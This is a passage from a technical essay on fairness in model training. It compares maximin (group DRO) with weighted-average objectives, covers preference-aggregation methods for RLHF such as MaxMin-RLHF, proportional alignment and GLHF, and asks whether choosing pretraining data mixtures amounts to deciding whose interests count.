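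At θ = 0.5 the gradients in the running example are 1 and −1, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. A developer could get the same model from ERM by collecting equal amounts of data from the two groups. But equal weights are not always right. If each unit of squared loss does four times as much harm to the minority, maximin equalizes θ² and 4(1 − θ)², which gives θ = 2/3 and a harm of 0.44 for each group. The corresponding weights on the groups' harms are 2/3 for the majority and 1/3 for the minority. A planner who gave the two groups' harms equal weight would choose θ = 0.8, which is better for the minority. Maximin can therefore do less than a sum does for a small group with a lot at stake.

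In this example, the maximin planner's weights changed from 0.5 and 0.5 to 2/3 and 1/3 because the harms changed. A utilitarian fixes the weights in advance and keeps them when the available models change, so a maximin planner is not just a utilitarian with unusual weights.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove a converse. Any minimum of a weighted sum is also a local solution to a maximin problem, if we first subtract a constant r_g from each group's loss:

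minimize the highest value of R_g − r_g

For the ERM solution θ = 0.1, the constants are 0.01 for the majority and 0.81 for the minority. A maximin planner would therefore choose the same solution as ERM on the 90/10 data if the planner considered a loss of 0.81 for the minority as acceptable as a loss of 0.01 for the majority. Słowik and Bottou recommend stating such constants openly because constants show more clearly than weights which gaps a developer has accepted.

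The equivalence is weaker for other losses. Under absolute loss, maximin also chooses θ = 0.5, but this is only one of the solutions that minimize the loss under ERM with equal weights. If loss is the square root of distance, which is not convex, maximin again chooses the balanced model θ = 0.5, but no weighted sum is minimized there. The weighted gradients still cancel, but the point is a maximum of the sum. Maximin can therefore select some balanced models that no utilitarian with fixed weights would choose.

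In practice, group DRO may miss these models too. Słowik and Bottou show that the usual algorithms, which adjust weights and minimize the weighted loss, fail to find a maximin solution when it isn't a local minimum of the weighted sum. They conclude that running such an algorithm does not differ substantially in practice from minimizing a well-chosen average.

### Maximin as a choice of data

A developer can also protect the worst-off group by changing the mixture weights, the proportions in which training draws on each group's data. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, prove this for models flexible enough to represent any bounded function, trained with squared loss or the negative-logarithm loss. The right mixture is the one whose lowest achievable average loss is highest. A model that achieves this loss on that mixture also solves the group DRO problem.

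In the running example, if the minority supplies a share α of the data, the θ that minimizes the average loss is α, and the resulting loss is α × (1 − α). This loss is 0.09 when α = 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when α = 0.5, where the minimizing θ is also the maximin solution.

The hardest mixture can contain more data from one group than the other. Suppose 10% of group A's labels for a question are "yes", compared with 60% of group B's. Under the negative-logarithm loss, the hardest mixture is the one whose labels are closest to evenly split between "yes" and "no". It takes 20% of its data from A and 80% from B, so that half the labels are "yes". The model then predicts "yes" with a probability of 0.5, and both groups have a loss of 0.69. With equal amounts of data from each group, the predicted probability would be 0.35, and group B's loss would be 0.80.

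To find the mixture, Thudi and Maddison fit a separate model to each group, use these models to estimate how hard each mixture would be, and adjust the proportions step by step. The developer can then train a new model on the chosen mixture or combine the group models. In tests with a decision-tree method, MixMax improved accuracy by 2.3% to 5.9%, in relative terms, over balancing the groups when their labels differed moderately. The DoReMi method also uses group DRO to set the mix of text for training language models.

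### Between the average and the worst case

The weighted sum and maximin are the two ends of a range of rules. Cousins applies the power-mean formula for welfare to losses, with weights w_g that add up to 1:

malfare = (sum over groups of w_g × R_g^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, malfare is the weighted average loss, and as p grows it approaches the highest group risk. The table shows the results of minimizing malfare in the running example, with the data shares as weights.

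| p | Chosen θ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Infinite (maximin) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The data shares are the same in every row, but they matter less as p rises, and in the last row they have no effect. Going from p = 1 to p = 2 gives the minority more than 60% of the improvement it would get from maximin, and raises average loss by about a third as much as maximin would.

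Cousins derives this family from axioms that only power means satisfy. Malfare must rise when any group's loss rises, change continuously with the groups' losses, and not depend on the groups' names. When we compare two outcomes, groups with the same loss in both must not affect the result. Doubling every loss must double malfare, and if every group has a loss of 1, malfare must be 1.

Another axiom, adapted from the Pigou-Dalton principle in welfare economics, requires that making losses more equal without changing their average never increases malfare. This holds only if p is at least 1. The corresponding axiom for welfare requires p to be at most 1, so only the weighted sum, where p equals 1, satisfies both. Maximin qualifies only as a limiting case, because it violates the first axiom by ignoring changes in the loss of any group other than the worst off.

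The axioms do not determine which p to use, so they don't favor ERM or maximin over the rules in between. They do help with estimation, because for any p of at least 1, the error in estimated malfare is no larger than the largest error in the estimated group risks. With two groups, losses between 0 and 1, and 100 examples from each group, the malfare estimate for a given model is within 0.15 of the true value at least 95% of the time. With 10,000 examples from each, it is within 0.015 at least 95% of the time.

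### Maximin for preference data

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought maximin to preference comparisons. They first prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. It concerns the gap between how well the trained model serves a group and how well a model trained only for that group would serve it. The gap is at least a constant times

ε × (1 − the group's share of the data)

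where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. (The proof sketch supports the square of this product, but the bound rises as the share falls in either case.)

The result is less dramatic than its name suggests. Reducing a group's share of the data from 10% to 1% raises the second factor only from 0.90 to 0.99. If two groups want incompatible responses, any model that treats them alike, even one trained by maximin, leaves at least one group with a gap.

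The proposed method has two stages. The first sorts raters into groups without using group labels. The developer starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In the second stage, each training step identifies the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

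The second stage needs a zero point for each group's rewards, which preference comparisons don't provide. The developer must choose one, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the reference model.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. But the majority barely cared about length and the minority barely cared about tone, so maximizing a correct sum of their utilities would also have produced short, positive reviews. Ordinary RLHF failed because it pooled the two groups' comparisons.

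A larger experiment used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 in place of human raters. The table gives results for one pair of groups. Accuracy is how often a single reward model predicted a group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, chose the trained model over the original.

| Ratio of raters | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Majority win rate | Minority win rate |
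|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 58% | 60% |

The reward model's accuracy for the minority fell below chance once the majority was twice as large. The win rates are less certain because they come from 50 prompts, so their standard error is about 7 percentage points.

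A more recent experiment also separates the groups but doesn't use maximin. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) sorted comparisons from 60 simulated raters into three clusters and fitted a reward model to each. Average accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The researchers call one group the majority, but they assigned 20 raters to each of the three types, so the gains are better evidence against pooling conflicting preferences than about small groups. They also stopped at the reward models, so they didn't have to decide how to trade them off when training a language model.

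### Proportional alignment

Another alternative to maximizing an average is to give each group's favorite response some of the time. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that when raters are almost evenly split, RLHF can produce one side's favorite every time, and a tiny change in the split would reverse the outcome.

Their method satisfies four axioms. Monotonicity means that ranking a response higher never makes it less likely. Pareto efficiency requires the method to favor one response over another if everyone prefers it. Population-proportional alignment requires the probability of each response to be at least some fraction of the share of people who like it best. Population-bounded manipulability sets a limit, based on a group's size, on how likely the group can make its favorite response by misreporting its preferences.

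Picking a person at random and giving their favorite response, a rule known as random dictatorship, would satisfy all four axioms. But pairwise comparisons do not show what share of people like each response best, so Kim and colleagues use an upper limit on that share. If a response loses to some rival among 60% of people, at most 40% can have it as their favorite. A response's upper limit is therefore its lowest win rate against any other response, and the method gives each response with a probability proportional to that limit.

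In the earlier example, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 55%. The values of u are 0.45 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C, which add up to 1.15, so the method chooses A 39% of the time, B 35% and C 26%. Each response's probability is at least 1/1.15, or 87%, of its share of first choices.

The guarantee can be much weaker when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pairwise win rates can guarantee more than 2/M of each group's share, where M is the number of responses. They also prove that no method can both satisfy proportional alignment and always choose a response that beats every other by majority. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their method's choices beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. Their method gave each film at least 49% of its proportional share,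 while RLHF gave some groups' favorites no chance of being chosen.

Proportional alignment still relies on each group's share of the data, but uses it as a probability. A group with 10% of the raters can expect its favorite response about 10% of the time, and if the raters are unrepresentative, so are the probabilities. A utilitarian would also object to the lower average gain. In the earlier example, where 60% of users gain 2 from response A and 40% lose 2, giving A only 60% of the time cuts it from 0.4 to 0.24.

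### Different responses for different groups

Much of the conflict disappears if a chatbot can respond differently to different users. Chatbots with user accounts often have information about their users, such as settings and saved memories. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information in a method called groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF).

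If each user belonged to exactly one group, the developer could run Nash learning separately for each group. But someone may be both over 50 and a coffee expert, and 20 overlapping groups can have about a million combinations. GLHF keeps one probability distribution over responses for each group, rather than one for each combination. It draws its response to a user from a weighted average of the distributions for all of that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the distributions and weights of the groups that include the rater.

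With enough comparisons, GLHF's worst-case distortion for each group matches the lowest possible for a whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite response, and the limit on departing from the reference model permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1 (no loss).

The guarantee for a group includes an error that is roughly proportional to

1 / √(T × p_g)

where T is the number of comparisons and p_g is the group's population share. Each comparison comes from a different, randomly chosen user, so p_g is also the group's expected data share. For a 1% group the error is about three times as large as for a 10% group, but the smaller group catches up if the developer collects ten times as many comparisons. GLHF removes the weighting effect of a small share and leaves the information effect.

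Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person in the training data, used other people's ratings to measure satisfaction, and considered six overlapping groups. Mean distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning, which means the group got roughly 93% of what its own best fixed policy would have given it, compared with 78% under Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the harm that a population-wide method did to some groups. In a second test, a language model playing 16 different personas rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" GLHF scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random choice 1.74.

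This remedy is unavailable when everyone must share one outcome, or when the law or the users themselves rule out treating groups differently.

### Small gains for a few, large losses for many

Harsanyi attacked maximin in 1975, in a critique of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Harsanyi objected that this rule gives the worst-off person absolute priority, even when a small gain for that person means large losses for everyone else. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and a doctor has only enough antibiotic to treat one. Maximin gives the drug to the patient who is dying of cancer and would live only a few months longer with it, rather than to the one who is otherwise healthy.

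Rawls had already replied, in 1974, that he meant maximin for the basic institutions of society, not for small decisions such as a doctor's choice of treatment. This reply defends Rawls better than it defends group DRO, because fitting a speech recognizer is more like choosing a treatment than designing basic institutions.

The same problem can arise in training. Suppose model X gives the majority a loss of 0.01 and the minority a loss of 0.50, while model Y gives both groups 0.49. Under maximin, the planner picks Y, which raises the majority's loss by 0.48 to lower the minority's by 0.01. A planner can avoid this result and still favor the badly off by minimizing a power mean of the groups' losses. With data shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this mean is lower for X at every exponent p up to about 110.

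The better argument for maximin is that it guards against uncertainty about who the users will be. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, the highest group risk equals the highest average loss that any mix of the groups could produce. A developer who chooses θ = 0.5 knows that average loss will be 0.25 whoever the users turn out to be. With θ = 0.1, it could be anything from 0.01 to 0.81. This argument is strong when the developer has no idea who will use the product, and it weakens as the developer learns the population shares.

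### Noisy labels

Group DRO can favor a group whose measured loss is high only because its labels are noisy. In the earlier example, random errors in the minority's labels added 0.5 to its measured loss without changing ERM's solution. The same errors move group DRO's solution from θ = 0.5 to θ = 0.75, where both groups' measured losses are 0.56. The minority's true loss there is only 0.06, so the majority is now the worse-off group.

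In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) propose comparing excess losses instead. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss any available model could give it. In the example, this removes the 0.5 and returns θ to 0.5. In one of their own examples, with one noisy group and one noise-free group, DRO picks a model with an excess loss of 0.21 for one group, although another model keeps both groups' excess losses at or below 0.03.

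The developer has to estimate the lowest achievable loss for each group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) does this by running a separate training process for each group. The estimate is likely to be poor for a group with few examples, so small groups are again at a disadvantage.

Excess loss can also hide harm. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers groups of patients with different medical tests on record. The lowest achievable loss can be higher for a group with fewer tests, even if its patients are otherwise the same. That group may have zero excess loss and still get worse predictions. Słowik and Bottou advise developers to check first whether each group's lowest achievable loss is acceptable. If it isn't, no version of DRO will help, and the developer needs better data or a better model.

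### Who draws the groups?

Maximin gives a group the same protection whatever its size, so recognizing one more group can change the model greatly. Suppose 1% of users, until now counted with the majority, want the value 3. ERM would give θ = 0.13, with an average loss of 0.17. Once the developer names this group, maximin gives θ = 1.5, halfway between the extremes, and the average loss is 2.05. If the developer doesn't name the group, maximin gives its members no special protection.

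Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, argue that developers can avoid choosing groups by applying a social welfare function to individuals. They suggest, for example, training a model to minimize its usual loss minus a multiple of social welfare. But maximin over individuals, like chi-square DRO, may protect people whose labels are wrong. Słowik and Bottou instead suggest releasing a system on an experimental basis, studying the examples it handles worst, and adding any vulnerable group the developer missed. With GLHF, developers can name more groups with little added error, because the error grows very slowly as the number of groups increases. Someone still has to choose the groups, and Brodkey and colleagues chose their coffee groups partly by judgment.

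### Strategic raters

Maximin rewards people for appearing badly off. In the running example, the minority can get θ = 1, its preferred value, by claiming to want 2, whereas under ERM it would have to claim to want 10. A smaller minority would have to exaggerate more under ERM, but under maximin a claim of 2 works for a group of any size. The majority can respond by exaggerating in the other direction.

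Kim and colleagues' method limits how much a group can gain this way. A group with 10% of the raters can never raise the probability of its favorite above 55%, and in the film experiment a version of the method cut the average gain from misreporting from 0.061 under RLHF to 0.001. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody can gain by lying, with random dictatorship as its main example. It also describes Median-of-MLEs, which comes close to preventing such gains by taking a median of separately fitted rewards. As with absolute loss, the median can leave a minority with no influence on the result.

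## Is choosing a data mixture a decision about whose interests count?

Choosing a data mixture is a decision about whose interests count if four conditions hold: the data sources correspond to groups of people, the mixture changes how well the model serves those groups, a gain for one group means a loss for another, and the developer could have chosen differently. All four can hold when a developer decides how many answers to include from each side of a moral disagreement. They mostly fail when a developer decides how much code to mix with books. Even when all four hold, the mixture weights alone do not show how much the developer cares about each group.

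### How developers set mixtures

Language models first learn from a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. The text comes from sources such as web pages, books and computer code, and the developer chooses what share of the training data each source supplies. The training budget is fixed, so raising one source's share always lowers the share left for the others, as *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) points out.

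The simplest rule is to sample each source in proportion to the amount of text it contains. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe these natural proportions as a common default. Uniform sampling gives every source the same share, and temperature sampling lies in between. If p_i is the natural share of source i, its sampling share is

p_i^(1/T) / (sum over all sources j of p_j^(1/T))

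Setting T = 1 keeps the natural proportions, and higher values of T move them toward equality. If one language supplies 10% of the text and another 90%, the smaller language's share rises to 18% at T = 1.43, 25% at T = 2 and 34% at T = 3.33. Chen and colleagues list eight multilingual models whose developers reported using at least one of these three values.

Developers also raise the shares of some sources by hand, usually because they consider the text to be of high quality, as with Wikipedia. In 2023, Xie, Pham and colleagues, in *DoReMi* (2023), replaced such judgments with an automatic procedure. They tested it on The Pile, a collection of 22 sources whose creators had set the default weights by rules of thumb. The procedure has three steps:

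1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, treating each source as a group. The algorithm raises the weight of sources with high excess loss, which here means the second model's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Average the weights over this training run, and use them to sample data for the full-size model.

In the resulting mixture, the share of general web text rose from the default 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture had lower loss on every source, even those whose shares had fallen, and its average accuracy on five tests rose by 6.5 percentage points. With a larger model in the second step, a different collection of web pages gained the most weight. The weights therefore depend on the procedure and do not measure a fixed importance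 of each source.

Later methods predict good mixtures from many small training runs. RegMix, which Mao and Du reanalyze, trains 512 tiny models on random mixtures of 17 sources, fits a formula that predicts loss from the mixture, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows that a simple linear formula is enough if the small runs use well-chosen mixtures. The developer also has to choose what the formula predicts. When the target was HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the best mixture used the maximum allowed amount of four of the 24 web topics: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. A version that assumed diminishing returns spread the data over eight topics and left out politics, although nobody had set out to exclude it.

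A developer can raise a small source's share only by repeating its text. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that about four passes over a text work as well as new text, after which the returns diminish. Suppose a language supplies 1% of a corpus that is twice as large as the training budget. With at most four passes, its share of training cannot exceed 8%. Natural proportions therefore limit how far a developer can depart from them.

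### Target weights and sampling weights

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, separate two sets of weights. The target weight w_i is how much the loss on source i counts in the developer's goal. The sampling weight h_i is the fraction of the training data that comes from source i, which is its mixture weight. The developer looks for the h that minimizes

sum over sources of w_i × L_i(h)

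where L_i(h) is the loss on source i after training on mixture h. The target weights state what the developer wants, and the sampling weights are a means of getting it. If the loss on each source measures harm to a group, the target weights are the developer's welfare weights.

In Dai and Zheng's theory, the loss on a source is approximately

L_i(h) = c_i × x_i^(−b_i) + A_i × (D × h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

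Here x_i is the share of the model's capacity used for source i, D is the total amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The first term comes from competition for capacity. Predicting text from any source takes basic skills such as grammar, but each source also requires specialized skills, and a model of limited size cannot learn them all. Training gives more capacity to sources with larger sampling weights. If this were the only effect, the best h would equal w, because training minimizes the losses weighted by h and the developer wants to minimize the same losses weighted by w.

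The second term is noise, which falls as the model sees more data from the source. It is larger for sources that are harder to learn, so the best mixture gives them more than their target weight. Suppose two sources have equal target weights, a_i is 1 for both, and the noise constants A_i are 1 and 4. Leaving out the other terms, the developer minimizes

1 / h_1 + 4 / h_2

At the minimum, 1 / h_1² equals 4 / h_2², so h_2 is twice h_1. The table gives the noise in units of 1/D.

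| Sampling weights | Noise, source 1 | Noise, source 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

An outsider who saw only the second mixture might conclude that the developer cares twice as much about source 2, although the targets are equal. An outsider who saw equal sampling might conclude that the developer cares equally about both sources, but equal sampling is best when the target weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which count source 1 four times as much. The earlier rule for how much data a minority should supply follows the same reasoning. If competition for capacity also matters, the best h_2 for equal targets lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

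Dai and Zheng tested the theory on 64 models trained on random mixtures of 17 sources. Its predictions of loss were off by 1.5% on average, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier formula and 2.1% for a version without the noise term. In most of their searches for the best mixture, they gave every source the same target weight, so GitHub counted as much as Wikipedia. This equal weighting is a convenient convention unrelated to how many people either source serves.

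A source can have a target weight of zero and still supply most of the data. Zhou and colleagues mixed WikiText, a small set of good Wikipedia articles, with web pages, and judged the models only on WikiText, so the web pages had a target weight of zero. The target stayed the same, but the best WikiText share fell as the training budget grew, because the model had to repeat the articles more often. For their largest model, the best share was 85 percentage points lower at the full budget than at a sixteenth of it, so at the full budget it was at most 15%. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) describes a theoretical case in which a model learns more about the target from another source's data than from the same amount of the target's own data.

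### Learned weights for preference comparisons

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to reward models in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They give each preference comparison its own weight and tune the weights so that the reward model does well on a small target set. Their algorithm trains the reward model for a while, calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on the target set, adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and repeats. It can also learn a rule that calculates weights for new comparisons from their content.

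The training data included 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses. One target set contained 6,796 comparisons about mathematics, science and coding, labeled by qualified people or by automatic checks of the answers. On other comparisons of this kind, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, 15% lower than equal weights did. The best method that only selects a subset of the data gave a loss of 0.619.

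Driss and colleagues want to reduce the need for subjective judgments about which data is good, but their method shifts much of that judgment to the choice of the target set. This is harmless if the questions have correct answers, since a careless judgment about algebra deserves less weight than a careful one. But if a developer used a target set of moral questions that only one group had labeled, the algorithm would tend to give more weight to people who agree with that group and less to people who don't, even though it has no information about who they are. Driss and colleagues did not test this case.

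### The social-choice view

The main argument for treating data choices as collective decisions comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that fitting one reward model to data from diverse sources already combines preferences, in a way that is hard to see and often flawed. Developers therefore combine preferences even when they don't consider how to do it. Conitzer and colleagues would start from everyone the system affects and, where asking them all is impossible, choose a representative sample or let people elect representatives.

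Their argument is about human feedback, in which people state what they prefer. It extends less obviously to pretraining, where most of the text expresses no preference about how a model should behave. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) do extend it in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They observe that a few people usually decide how to collect and select data, although the results affect many. In their proposal, the developer divides the data into types, people say what mix they would like, and a voting rule combines their answers into one mix.

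Suppose three people want 10%, 20% and 60% of a corpus to be in languages other than English. Minimizing squared loss gives the average of their answers, 30%, and minimizing absolute loss gives the median, 20%. Deciding the mixture by vote therefore means choosing between the two losses again.

Bachmann and colleagues say that the result could set the dataset's composition or the weights on the types of data. Dai and Zheng's distinction suggests that people should vote on target weights instead. In the two-source example, people who care equally about both sources might well vote for equal sampling, which raises the average noise from 4.5 to 5. Voters can reasonably say which results matter to them, but few can know which mixture produces those results.

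### Objections from sources and transfer

One objection is that sources such as GitHub, patents and mathematics problems are not people and have no interests. The people who wrote a text are also often not the people who will use the model. Driss and colleagues got their best results by adding labels from a language model to human ones, so part of the weight went to comparisons that no person had made.

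But a source can correlate with a group even if the developer never thinks about groups. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) selects web pages by how central their website is in the web's link network. Central sites tend to be large and mostly in English, while peripheral sites include small organizations, niche communities and pages in other languages. A rule based only on links therefore changes how much text comes from each community. The researchers did not measure the effect on demographic representation.

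Transfer between sources is a more serious objection. If a group benefits mainly from other people's text, its own share of the data is a poor predictor of how well the model will serve it. The DoReMi mixture cut arXiv's share by more than 95% and still lowered the loss on arXiv papers. Mao and Du found that several sources that looked unhelpful on their own became useful in combination, especially with web text. An earlier section gave similar evidence for groups whose inputs the network represents in similar ways. In such cases, a developer may help a group more by sampling other people's data.

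Transfer between sources can make one mixture better than another for every source, but it cannot remove every conflict between mixtures. The DoReMi mixture was better than the default for every source, so choosing it over the default sacrificed nobody's interests. Once no change to the mixture would help every source, any change that helps some sources hurts others. In the two-source example, moving from equal sampling to the best mixture lowers the noise for source 2 from 8 to 6 but raises it for source 1 from 2 to 3. A larger training budget reduces the noise for both sources, so the choice of mixture matters less.

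### Four cases

#### Code and books

Programmers and readers of novels want different things from a language model, but many people are both. Neither GitHub nor a collection of books represents a definite group. DoReMi cut the share of GitHub from 4.3% to 1.8% and the share of the largest book collection from 6.8% to 2.2%, and the loss still fell on both. A small model, though, might have to give up some skill at fiction to get better at code. Its developer would then be choosing which customers to serve, as any maker of a specialized product does, and people who wanted the other skill could usually find another model.

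#### Dialects of one language

Here the sources correspond more closely to groups. The groups do not necessarily want different answers, though, because a model can reply to each person in their own dialect. They compete only for model capacity and the training budget. If the model is large and can recognize the dialects, adding data for the smaller dialect may make the model only slightly worse for speakers of the larger one. A developer who gives both dialects equal target weight may need to sample the less familiar one more heavily, as in the two-source example.

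The conflict is greater when a prompt does not reveal the user's dialect. If someone asks for a short story in standard spelling, the model has to use one dialect's vocabulary, and it will tend to use the one that was most common in training.

#### Two camps that disagree on a moral question

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a data mixture can favor one group over another. The researchers used survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups, including 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans. They trained three language models on 11 mixtures, with one group's answers making up from 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of 10 percentage points.

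The models' answers followed the mixture and exaggerated it. With all five training procedures, when one group supplied a majority of the answers, the model gave that group's answer even more often than the group's share. The exaggeration remained when the researchers compared the full probabilities, so counting only each model's most probable answer was not the only cause. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before they answered, although the answers still followed the mixture. On questions outside the training data, the models' answers also shifted toward the larger group's, mainly as its share rose from 50% to 70%.

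All four conditions hold in this experiment. Each example expresses one group's answer, the mixture changes the model's answers, a multiple-choice question allows only one reply, and any of the 11 mixtures could have been chosen. It is less clear what people lose when a chatbot gives an answer they disagree with. Liu and colleagues stress that a group's most common answer does not represent all its members. A real product can also avoid part of the conflict. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could list several positions in one response or vary its response between occasions.

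#### Annotators from different countries

When a developer hires raters by country, each data source is a group of people, and the developer decides how many to hire in each. Whether the groups' interests conflict depends on the prompt. Raters in India and Italy will probably agree about which of two responses gives the correct boiling point of water, but they may disagree about which gives better advice on caring for elderly parents. The number of raters from each country therefore matters for some prompts in a dataset and not for others.

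A chatbot that knows where its user lives could give different advice in each country, which would remove much of the conflict between countries. This would not help people who disagree with most people in their country, and hiring by country does not guarantee them any influence.

### Capability as the aim

Developers can reply that they choose mixtures to make models more capable, not to take sides. This is a good answer when one mixture produces a better model for everybody, but a weaker one when capability does not determine the choice. Liu and colleagues tested their models on eight general benchmarks and found that scores did not change systematically with the mixture of opinions. A developer who aims only at such scores has no reason to prefer a split of 70 to 30 over an even one, so the choice will depend on something else, such as which answers were easiest to collect.

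A developer who chooses a data mixture to improve capability also has to choose which capabilities to measure. If the target is a benchmark like HellaSwag, the topics that improve its score get a larger share of the training data. Not every choice of benchmark is a statement about whose interests count, but "we optimized performance" is an incomplete description until the developer says on which tests and for whose questions.

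### Is an unintended weight a decision?

A developer who keeps the proportions of a downloaded dataset has not judged that one group matters more than another. Inferring welfare weights from the results, as Hu and Chen do, would not reveal such a judgment.

Responsibility does not require intention, however. We can reasonably hold developers responsible for an effect that they could have foreseen and avoided without giving up too much. Both conditions are matters of degree. Since Liu and colleagues' experiments, a developer who trains on opinions can foresee that the larger group's answers will prevail. Other effects are much harder to foresee. In another of their experiments, models with strong opinions answered 5,000 school mathematics problems, and the researchers trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved toward the same opinions, although the training data contained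 no questions about opinions.

The two small models that DoReMi needs took 8% as much computing power as the final training run. Developers who already train hundreds of small models to choose a mixture could test each one on questions from different groups with some extra evaluation. They would need suitable test questions for each group, and producing these may take the most work.

An unintended weight becomes a decision about whose interests count when the developer learns what the weight does, has a workable alternative, and keeps the weight anyway. A developer who avoids finding out is more to blame than one who could not have known.

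### Are natural proportions neutral?

Natural proportions have two advantages as a default. According to Chen and colleagues, they minimize the maximum number of times any source is repeated. They also hardly depend on how the developer divides the data into sources. For example, Baniecki and colleagues divide the same web pages first into 24 topics and then into 288 combinations of topic and format. Uniform sampling over the combinations would give more weight to a topic that appears in many formats, while natural proportions would hardly change.

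These technical advantages do not make the proportions fair. The amount of text from a group depends on how many of its members write online, how much they write, and which pages a crawler collects, so someone who posts daily counts for more than someone who only reads.

The natural proportions of a corpus are unclear because they depend on how the text is counted. Xie and colleagues measure sources in tokens, the pieces into which a program called a tokenizer divides text, and note that the shares vary with the tokenizer. If a corpus contains the same books in two languages, and the tokenizer cuts the second language into twice as many tokens as the first, the second language has two thirds of the tokens but half of the books.

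An even split is not always neutral either, because its effect depends on the model's earlier training. Liu and colleagues took models that already leaned toward one party and trained them further on new mixtures. With supervised fine-tuning, a roughly even mixture removed the lean. With direct preference optimization, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to become balanced. Since balanced data does not guarantee a balanced model, a developer who wants one has to measure the model's lean.

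### What developers could disclose

Some developers publish their sampling weights. Xie and colleagues give the share of all 22 sources before and after their procedure, and developers of several multilingual models have reported their sampling temperatures. Information about people is scarcer. Sana and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely include demographic data as detailed as PRISM's. If a developer has not recorded who the raters are, even the developer cannot tell how much weight each group has.

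Sampling weights alone would not answer the question in any case, since the same weights can serve very different targets. It would be more useful to publish the target, together with each group's results under the mixtures that the developer considered. Suppose a developer compares two mixtures:

| Mixture | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Choosing X over Y lowers the majority's loss by 0.1 and raises the minority's by 0.3. If the developer is minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses, this choice makes sense only if the minority's weight is at most 0.25. An outsider could compare that figure with the minority's share of the users and ask the developer to explain the difference. If Y had the lower loss for both groups, choosing X would be a mistake and would not show whose interests the developer puts first.
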